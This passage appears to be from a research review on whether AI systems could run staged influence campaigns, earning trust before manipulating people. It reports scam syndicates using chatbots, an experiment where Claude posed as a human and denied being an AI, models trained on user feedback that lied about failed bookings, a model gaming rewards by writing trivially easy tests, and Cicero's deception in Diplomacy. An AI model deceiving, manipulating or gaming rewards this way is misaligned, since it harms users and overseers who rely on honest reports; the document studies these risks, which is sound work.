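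Romance baiting is better documented than any of the influence operations in earlier sections. Interviews describe the harmless conversations, scripts and playbooks show their purpose, and victims' losses, often tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, show that the exploitation succeeded. But these accounts can't show how often the method works on an ordinary person, because the workers discard unpromising targets early. They also can't show how much of the result depends on friendship. For example, one victim refused to invest for a long time because it seemed too risky. The scammer praised this caution, then suggested that the victim help manage his account and decide how much to put in. Making a small request before a large one can work even without much trust.

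### Who does the work

Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar worked on the Hook and the Line. Trafficking victims sketched the division's floor plans, and human resources staff confirmed the numbers. The other 13% were managers who handled the Sinker, the money laundering and the technology. Other operations may divide their staff differently, but specialised roles seem to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs.

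The figure gives a rough idea of what it takes to run a harmless phase when people do the talking. The hand-offs also show that one operator can earn a victim's trust and another can exploit it, because the victim trusts the persona, which stays the same when a new operator takes over the account.

The syndicates already use AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from a victim's chat history. In a few trials, one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. No insider described an AI running the whole Line by itself. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The illustration of when to pivot suggested that cheaper labour would lengthen the harmless phase, but the syndicates already had cheap labour.

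Gressel and colleagues expect the syndicates to automate the first two stages and keep skilled people for the third. If they do, the AI will chat about food and work and never ask a victim for anything. The moderation filters that the researchers tested on such conversations did not recognise them as scams.

### A week on WhatsApp

To find out whether an AI could carry out the Line, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from the first author's university and its networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was asked to chat on WhatsApp with two partners, one of them an AI, for at least 15 minutes each a day for seven days. Thirty-two people enrolled, ten withdrew, and the results cover the other 22.

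Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote the AI's messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each day's chat so that the AI could refer back to it. Other software made the messages look human by splitting long ones into bursts, adding small typing errors and delaying the replies. After a long silence, the AI could restart the conversation if the participant seemed open to it. One line in its instructions made it deny being an AI. In a separate test, the researchers asked three models five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and every model kept up the pretence every time.

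The AI posed as a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, always of the opposite sex to the participant, although the conversations stayed platonic. It followed a daily plan, and in the first days it talked about hobbies, food and childhood memories. On day four, it claimed to have a fever and wrote only short messages, to win sympathy. On day five, it mentioned it was helping a friend improve a productivity app. On day seven, it asked the participant to download and review the app.

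The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training. They followed the same general approach with their own profiles, and on day seven they asked participants to install a puzzle app. Both apps were harmless.

Participants rated their trust in each partner in a survey at the end of the week. The questions came from three established scales and asked, for example, whether participants could confide in the partner, whether the partner would keep a promise, and whether the chats had made them feel less lonely. Averaged together, the answers showed higher trust in the AI (p = 0.007). If participants had trusted both partners equally, a gap at least that large would have arisen by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies.

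The AI's advantage was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.02). It was less certain for reliability, such as keeping promises (p = 0.08). This difference matters for political persuasion, where a source gains more from seeming knowledgeable than from being likeable.

Asked to install the app, 46% of participants complied with the AI and 18% with the human.

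### How much 22 people can show

The percentages come to about ten people who installed the app at the AI's request and four who did so at the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but report no test of it. Whether it is significant depends on how many people agreed to both requests. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If none of them did, the p-value is 0.18, which is weak evidence of a difference. The evidence that people trusted the AI more is stronger than the evidence that they complied with it more.

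The requests also differed. The AI's persona had spoken two days earlier about working on the productivity app, so trying it was a favour to a friend. Participants may have had less reason to care about a puzzle game. An experiment designed to isolate the effect of trust would have both partners make the same request.

The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which is another reason to doubt that the installations measured trust earned during the week. Participants may well assume that an app is safe if anyone on a university research team asks them to install it, an advantage that a scammer texting a stranger doesn't have.

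Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, perhaps because they liked it more, or because it replied more often and more attentively than the university staff, who were chatting as part of their jobs. One participant praised it as a very good listener, and another called its company "almost addictive". The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice and a desperate motive, so the staff were probably easier to beat than real scammers would be.

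The study's most important limit, as evidence about staged campaigns, is that every participant got the request on day seven. It compares an AI with a human after a week, but without a group whom the AI asked on day one, it can't show what the week of friendship added. Many people might have installed a harmless app for a friendly stranger straight away.

Even so, it shows that an AI can pass as human for a week with people who have agreed to talk to it. When the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, it kept up the disguise by claiming to be forgetful. Some participants had doubts, usually because their partner knew so much, but nearly all of them explained their doubts away. One wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

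Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Some participants may instead have half suspected it earlier and kept talking because they enjoyed the conversation, much as some of Delmer's listeners kept listening.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The second experiment is much larger and concerns political views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

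- a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

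If the experiment's three groups were about equal, with roughly 1,050 people in each, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 SD either way. Adjusting for people's earlier views would make it narrower. By this rough estimate, the effect of covert argument is so small that its true value could easily be zero, and it is unlikely to be above 0.12 SD, a third of the effect of the open conversation. The gap between the two methods is far too large to be due to chance.

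The meaning of the gap depends largely on how often users brought up the policy, because the average includes those who never mentioned it and so never heard the chatbot's case. If only 9% of users raised it, and they moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average across all users would be about 0.03 SD, almost exactly the observed result. Covert argument would then work as well as open argument on the people who heard it, and the average would be small because few did. But if most users discussed the policy every week, the same average would mean that covert argument is very weak.

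It also matters whether users noticed the pattern. A chatbot that takes the opposite side every time a subject comes up could start to look biased, especially to someone with firm views. A user who noticed might discount what it said or stop asking. Each time the policy came up, the chatbot had another chance to persuade the user, but the user also had another chance to notice the bias.

Timing may also have widened the gap. A user who discussed the policy in the second week had six weeks to drift back toward their earlier view before the experiment ended, whereas the open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, the effect of a single conversation fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 by the follow-up survey. People who have just had an openly persuasive conversation may also guess what the researchers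 hope to find and adjust their answers, which is less likely when the persuasion is hidden.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments assigning people to argue about politics with a chatbot probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such an argument. This reasoning is strong for assistants that people use for their own purposes. Most people open a chatbot for help with something, which may have little to do with economic policy.

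Even a 1 pp effect, if real, could be valuable to an operator whose assistant had millions of users. But the experiment's chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A real operator would want to push everyone the same way, and could only strengthen the views of users who already agreed.

### Why the two results differ

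The two experiments tested different methods on different outcomes.

| | Seven-day study | Eight-week experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants thought they were talking to | a person | a chatbot |
| Who could raise the subject | the AI | mainly the user |
| Attempt to influence | one direct request on day seven | covert arguments whenever the subject arose |
| Measure of success | installing an app | changing one's view of a policy |
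| Comparison | a human partner | an unmodified chatbot |

The choice of outcome probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. A person can install an app in a minute as a favour, without changing their mind about anything, whereas agreeing with a chatbot about an economic policy means giving up a view they already hold. The seven-day study is therefore more relevant to an operator who wants a favour, such as a document or some money, while the eight-week experiment is better evidence about propaganda, which aims to change opinions.

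The AI in the seven-day study also took the initiative, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait. It chose the topics, prepared its request two days in advance, and wrote first when the participant fell silent. A persona that befriends someone can bring up politics at any time, as a human friend would, so the reassuring conclusion of Velez and colleagues applies less well to personas than to assistants. It may not apply to companion chatbots either, if people open them to chat about whatever comes up.

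The two studies also differed in how much contact participants had with the AI. Participants in the seven-day study had promised to spend at least an hour and three quarters with it over the week, and many spent more. They told it about their lives, and it told them about its supposed family and past relationships. The eight-week experiment lasted longer, but its length is a poor measure of how much persuasion participants received, because the persuasive part was limited to whatever users happened to say about one policy.

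*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggests that posing as a human gave the first AI no advantage. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

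If that holds for politics, the covert chatbot's users should have been easier to persuade because they knew it was an AI. But exercise times are a low-stakes subject, and people may defend their views on the economy more readily. Posing as a human may also matter more when an AI asks for a favour than when it makes an argument. Someone may want to help a sick friend with an app but feel no duty to help a program.

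The biggest difference for the question of staging is that the covert chatbot was free to start arguing on the first day. It had no harmless phase, so if a user asked about the policy before finding the chatbot useful, it argued without having earned any trust. This is close to Delmer's mixture of cover and dirt. The economic models suggested that a steady mixture would often serve a manipulator at least as well as a sharp pivot. The mixture achieved almost nothing here, which is some evidence against that suggestion, but the models assume that the manipulator decides how much deception to include, and in this experiment the users largely decided.

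### Weeks of help, then an open argument

The third group in the eight-week experiment looks more like the target of a staged campaign. These people used an ordinary, helpful chatbot for weeks before facing an attempt to persuade them. The attempt produced a shift of 21 percentage points, which is large for political persuasion.

The experiment can't show whether the weeks of ordinary use contributed to the 21 pp effect, because it had no comparison group who had the same persuasive conversation without having used the chatbot first. The effect is larger than the 12.9 pp in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, but the two studies asked about different subjects, and some opinions are much easier to change than others, so the difference doesn't show that the earlier weeks mattered. Those weeks could have raised the effect, made no difference, or even lowered it if people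 had learned where the chatbot tends to go wrong.

The third group also differs from a staged campaign because the persuasion was open. People who know that someone is trying to persuade them can prepare to resist, so an operator with a hidden aim would avoid warning them. In the covert group, the assistant hid its persuasion but didn't wait to earn trust before starting. No group had an assistant that stayed harmless for weeks and then covertly used the trust it had earned. The experiment is good evidence that slow covert argument does little on average, but it leaves the staged strategy almost untested.

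### Does contact with an AI build trust?

The staged strategy also depends on whether people come to trust an AI more over weeks, which neither experiment tracked. Trials of chatbots as companions give part of the answer.

The most informative study is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model by adjusting its internal activity, a technique called steering. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experience and tried to build a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy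 debates, and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations.

In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. People had grown used to the warmth, and had also begun to like the colder versions more than they had at first. A moderately warm version did better than the warmest one on both appeal and attachment.

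People's sadness when their conversations ended, a sign of attachment, instead rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly more with the warmer versions. Most of this increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, so they may have been reacting more to the coming loss than to a growing bond. They also came to feel less understood by the AI. Waiting might help someone who planned to exploit attachment, although anyone relying on charm would do best to act early.

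For an operator, the most useful measure in the trial is reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and using information it had given. Warmth raised reliance by less than 3 points, and the subject of conversation made more difference. People who discussed personal matters scored almost 9 points higher than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. They also became more willing to share personal information. This would support the scammers' preference for talking about feelings and daily life. However, reliance also included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which would come more naturally to someone who had already been doing so. People also rated the personal conversations less helpful than the policy ones, so their reliance doesn't show that they found the advice good.

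Memory had little effect. Participants easily noticed whether the AI remembered them, but its memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, and only slightly increased their sense of it as a friend. The AI's manner and the subject of conversation mattered more in this trial, even though remembering people is supposed to be one strength of personal influence. This fits with the WhatsApp personas, which easily got away with forgetting a name.

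Another 1,506 people talked to one of the versions only once. A month later, which version they had used made no detectable difference to how much they wanted an AI companion in the future. Among the daily users, the warmer versions had increased that desire by about 6 points. Four weeks with the warmer versions also increased belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points, while a single conversation produced no clear change.

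This last result is the closest the trial comes to persuasion. The warm versions acted every day as if they had feelings, and people's beliefs about AI moved in that direction, although a single conversation had no effect. Repeated contact can therefore shift an opinion that one conversation does not, at least when the opinion is about the speaker. Accepting the AI's view of an economic policy would be a further step, and the trial studied attachment, not political persuasion. The behaviour that changed people's beliefs was also present from the start, so the AI never switched from winning trust to steering beliefs.

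Other trials suggest that people differ in how attached they become. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who initially trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, came to depend on it more. This makes a link between trust and influence hard to interpret, because some people may already be more trusting. Scammers who filter their targets look for such people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one group chat with the companion Replika for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks while another played word games. Such a control group can separate the effect of the chatbot from that of a daily routine. But the study was designed to learn how companions affect people's social lives, and a companion can do that without steering anyone's beliefs.

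There is some evidence that people agree with a helpful AI more over time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) had people discuss news with an AI that helped them recognise false stories. Over a month, their rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while their own reasoning in the conversations did not measurably improve. The rise might reflect growing trust or sensible learning, since the AI did help them in the sessions where they used it. Either would help a manipulator, because an AI that had been right for four weeks could then give a false verdict, like the enemy in Sobel's model, to people who had become more ready to accept it. But the rise in agreement doesn't show that they would accept it, because people may agree with an accurate adviser only as long as the advice looks accurate.

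### Four weekly arguments with the same model

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) tracks both trust and opinion over four weeks. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each talked once a week to one of four language models. Each person kept the same model and the same subject throughout, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Before each session, they answered questions about how much they trusted language models. Afterward, they reported how convinced they still were of their original arguments, how far the conversation had changed their opinion, and how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

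Carrillo and colleagues publish the conversations and answers but do not report how persuasive the models were. Researchers could use the data to check whether people whose trust rose between the first and third weeks changed their opinions more in the fourth. Carrillo and colleagues did check that the trust questions measured the same thing every week, because comparing trust over time would mean little otherwise.

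The study is a poor test of a staged campaign, though, because the model and the user argued from the first minute, with no initial period in which the model was merely helpful or friendly. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the user's opening argument and never to let the user change the subject, and cards on the screen encouraged the user to challenge the model. The trust questions were also about language models in general, so a person's answer could change because of something ChatGPT did at work that week rather than anything the model in the study did.

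The opinion measures also have problems. Participants had to judge how much their opinions had changed, which is harder than stating an opinion before and after. In the published data, one participant answered 100 out of 100 for being convinced of their initial arguments and 50 out of 100 for how much the conversation had changed their opinion. This person may have learned something new about climate change that left the original argument intact, or may have answered carelessly. The study also had no comparison group without persuasive conversations, so an analyst couldn't separate the models' influence from that of climate news during the same month.

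The people who stayed to the end may be unusual too. More than 2,600 registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 of those passed the quality checks. People who dislike arguing with a machine probably left after the first week. A real operator also loses such people, and the scammers drop them on purpose, but a study that leaves them out will overstate how much an ordinary person would come to trust the AI.

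## Could an AI system learn this strategy without being told to?

The AI that befriended people on WhatsApp followed a plan that Gressel and colleagues had written. In an instructed strategy like this, a person designs the staged campaign and the AI carries it out. A strategy is learned when nobody writes a plan, but the AI's training rewards some result and earning trust first turns out to be a good way to get it.

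An instructed strategy leaves a record, such as the daily plan for the WhatsApp chats, but a learned one may not, because the developers may not know it exists. An AI's skill at following a deceptive plan is also a poor guide to whether it would develop one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested AI agents that were told to deceive and agents that had only an incentive to. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived often when told to, but much less with only the incentive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, remained highly deceptive without being told to deceive.

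### How delayed rewards can favour patience

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. The usual aim is to maximise the total reward over a whole training episode, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be worth taking if it increases later rewards. The reward horizon is how far ahead rewards count towards that total.

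In a hypothetical example, an AI talks to the same person in five sessions and receives one point for each of its claims about a tax that the person accepts. If it argues from the start, the person accepts a few claims and then grows wary. If it spends the first three sessions just being helpful, the person accepts many claims in the last two.

| Policy | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Total |
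|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue from the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Help first, argue later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Training on the total reward favours helping first. Training on each session's reward alone favours arguing, because arguing earns 3 points in the first session and helping earns 0, and later points aren't credited to what the AI did in that session. Developers often discount later rewards, which reduces the advantage of helping first. If each session counts 90% as much as the one before, helping first still scores higher, by 8.3 to 7.0. At 80%, arguing from the start scores higher, by 6.2 to 5.5. The enemy in Sobel's model reasons about the same choice, but a system in training only has to try both policies often enough for training to reinforce the one that scores higher.

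Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show in *MONA* that a language model can learn to set up a later reward. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a computer program and then write the program itself, with a reward at each step. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, for example because they all had the same answer. Almost any program would pass them. The model stopped doing this when they trained each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step would be later. The experiment had only two steps and no human whose trust the model could earn, but the easy tests served the same purpose as the harmless phase of an influence campaign, because they looked acceptable and made the next reward easier to get.

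A short reward horizon removes the incentive to plan ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that a system won't do so. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. A long horizon isn't enough by itself for a system to learn this strategy. To wait before steering a particular person's beliefs, the system also needs some record of their earlier sessions, or it can't tell the first day from the fortieth.

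### Recommenders that give up clicks to get more later

The clearest case of an AI system learning to put long-term reward ahead of immediate reward comes from recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a simple recommender on simulated users. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks.

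A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Each right-wing article therefore got the system 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one would have. But it also made the user more partisan, which raised their chance of clicking on later left-wing articles, up to 75%.

The system learned to use this effect in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now preferred more strongly. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on. It could not usefully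 shift centrists' tastes, so it recommended what they already liked.

Nobody told the system to work in phases, and it gave up clicks early on to get more later. But Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that an algorithm can find such an effect, not that real readers would respond this way. A cruder policy, which recommended sources at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever had done best, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the manipulative policy even though a safer one did about as well. It also suggests that the system gained little by giving up early clicks. The system also changed what users liked rather than how much they trusted a source, which is what a staged campaign changes.

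*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that planned over a long horizon with one that considered only the next choice, again on simulated users. The far-sighted system scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one, by pushing users towards tastes that made them more predictable. Judged by the users' initial preferences, its recommendations scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the short-sighted system's. The short-sighted system also shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate.

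### Training on users' approval

Language models can learn to manipulate people without being trained for long-term rewards. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model lied to users that failed bookings had gone through, and it encouraged users who wanted to hear that their drug use was fine.

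Williams and colleagues then set up therapy-style chats in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and behaved well with nearly everyone else. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to notice.

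This is good evidence that manipulation can emerge from a reward that doesn't include it, but weak evidence about staging, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. In one setting, the model played down the risks of something like smoking, and the user tried it, enjoyed it and gave better ratings. The payoff was delayed, but the manipulation came first, whereas in a staged campaign it comes after harmless content. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. They blame unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, so the result doesn't show that longer horizons are safe.

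### Questions first, requests later

More recent work trains models to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) bases the sender's reward on how much it gains from a message to a receiver that does not learn. This reward gives the sender no incentive to build a relationship with the receiver.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small model to persuade in conversations of up to six turns. Another model played the person to be persuaded, for example a patient or an employee. After each of its replies, the researchers asked that model three yes-or-no questions outside the conversation: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. The persuader received a reward when the answers improved and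 a larger one if the conversation ended in agreement.

The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the three questions. It also developed phases that were not in its instructions. About 80% of its opening messages asked about the other side's concerns, and by the middle of the conversation it was offering detailed plans and asking for a commitment.

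The model learned to persuade in a particular order, trying to understand the other person before pushing them. But its opening questions were part of the persuasion, not a harmless phase that hid it. The model also gave up little by asking them, since it was rewarded almost at once for seeming to understand. The simulated people followed rules that made them resist pressure and repetition, so patience would naturally help. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no such training, showed a similar pattern when the researchers asked it to persuade. A model may have picked up this order from human writing, where good salespeople also ask questions first.

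### Did Cicero make alliances in order to break them?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Promises aren't binding, so a player can befriend a neighbour for several turns and then invade. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games online against people who had not been told which games included an AI, and scored more than twice the human average. The paper *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, said that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that it sometimes changed its mind.

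Park, Goldstein and colleagues read the game records and disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023). In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany it was ready to attack. They argue that this was premeditated deception rather than a change of plan, because Cicero had planned the attack before it reassured England.

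The order of the messages is good evidence that Cicero misled England, but Cicero's design makes a long-term plan to win trust less likely. One part of Cicero chose moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the moves planned for the current turn. For later turns, the messages relied on a model that imitated human players, who often make promises they don't keep. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero did not consider how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The part that evaluated positions also ignored conversations. Cicero therefore planned its moves far ahead but not its messages, and had no way to calculate that England's trust would be worth more three turns later.

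The system could still deceive without such a plan. Another part of it rejected messages that would make its intended move less effective, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack. A filter like that could favour reassuring messages over frank ones.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 later games between Cicero and people who knew that an AI was playing. Cicero won 20 of them. Software that compared promised moves with actual ones found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans and in 1.5% of messages between humans. Cicero persuaded humans to change a move in 10.9% of its attempts, about half the success rate of other humans. These figures don't settle the dispute, because about half of the software's flags were false alarms and it could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance. But they suggest that Cicero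 won mainly through tactics, and they make it a poor example of an AI that learned to win by earning trust.

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. A player building trust for one decisive betrayal would keep most promises until then, so this high rate of broken promises could equally reflect carelessness.

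### Why most assistants may never learn it

A staged campaign needs a later aim, and most assistants have no lasting goal of persuading anyone. Their reward depends on doing what users ask, and favouring one particular opinion, about a tax for example, would not increase it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on political questions learned to agree strongly with whatever view each user held, so it had no view of its own to steer them towards.

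Many training episodes are also short. Even a long one, such as a coding task with hundreds of steps, gives a model no practice in building a relationship if the reward doesn't depend on anyone's trust.

Warmth is therefore weak evidence of a learned strategy. If users reward friendly or flattering replies, a model can learn to be friendly in each reply without any later purpose. Liu and colleagues found that rewarding a persuader too much for goodwill hindered the pivot. When they doubled the weight on the three questions, the model made its listeners just as receptive, but full agreement fell to 30%.

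Current models also don't seem to save their deception for targets who trust them. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, a target's initial trust had little effect on how often models lied, although it strongly affected whether the lies worked. A patient deceiver would lie more often to targets who already trusted it. In the long working relationships simulated in *LH-Deception* (2025), the models that deceived most ended up least trusted by the AI supervising them. This suggests that they deceived throughout rather than waiting for a good moment.

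These reasons are weaker for a product whose developer rewards it for keeping people over months. Recommender systems already work towards this. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for current user behaviour that predicts whether people will keep coming back, so that a system can be rewarded for encouraging that behaviour. A companion chatbot trained in a similar way would have a long-term goal and a reason to encourage attachment. Its pivot might be commercial rather than political, such as an attempt to stop someone from cancelling a subscription.

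### What would show a learned staged strategy

Researchers would have good evidence that an AI had learned this strategy on its own if it passed up early chances to persuade someone, despite an immediate reward for taking them, and later used the trust it had gained to persuade them. Nobody could have given the AI this plan, and the early restraint should disappear when researchers repeat the training with trust no longer affecting later rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a similar comparison to define manipulation by recommender systems. They ask whether the system would have learned to recommend the same things if its recommendations had no effect on users' tastes.

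Their own recommender comes closest to learning this strategy, since it accepted an early loss for a later gain and left alone users it could not usefully change. But it worked on simulated tastes within a single session. Williams and colleagues observed learned manipulation in a language model, and Liu and colleagues observed learned phases, but neither team trained a model over separate sessions with the same person, so their experiments could not have shown whether a language model would learn to be harmless for weeks because trust is useful later.

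## What do current tests of AI persuasion measure, and what do they miss?

Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, nearly always in a single session. These experiments give good estimates of how much one conversation can change the beliefs of someone who has agreed to have it. The success of a staged campaign also depends on what happens before that conversation and on whether the target agrees to have it.

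### The standard design

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which involved several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

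The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues and produced 76,977 responses. On average, a conversation lasted nine minutes and shifted people's views by a little over 9 points. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model.

Persuasion depended mainly on how much information the model gave. A model told to offer facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between the experimental conditions. Deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and drawing out the other person's experiences, was less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

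Models that gave more information were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may have been a side effect of making so many claims.

Personalisation made AI models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others using up to nine further facts, such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than 1 point. The result suggests that an operator may gain little from using weeks of friendly conversation to tailor arguments to each target. But a friend learns much more in three months than a short questionnaire can collect. The experiments also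 didn't test whether people give more weight to the views of someone who has listened to them for that long.

### Against debaters and fundraisers

The June 2026 study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with human persuaders using the same basic design, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each debater was paid to prepare for about eight hours. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

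| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters got another eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

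The AI's lead came largely from speed. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

This matters for covert campaigns because an AI posing as a person can't write 300 words in a second without raising suspicion. It has to slow down, as the AI on WhatsApp did, and so loses much of what made it better than experts. An AI as persuasive as a coached debater would still be very useful to an operator.

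In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. The canvassers had worked for a firm that once raised money for the charity. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away pennies may be weak evidence about real-world donations. Donations are a better measure than opinion ratings because people gave up real money, but the amounts were much smaller than the savings that romance scammers take.

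### Comparing models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. In the first experiment, a conversation with an AI raised support for the lower fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5 points.

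The second experiment tested models from late 2025. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7% of people, GPT-5 14.5%, Gemini 3 13.6% and Grok 4 10.7%. The models ranked in the same order on college fees, but those estimates were much less certain.

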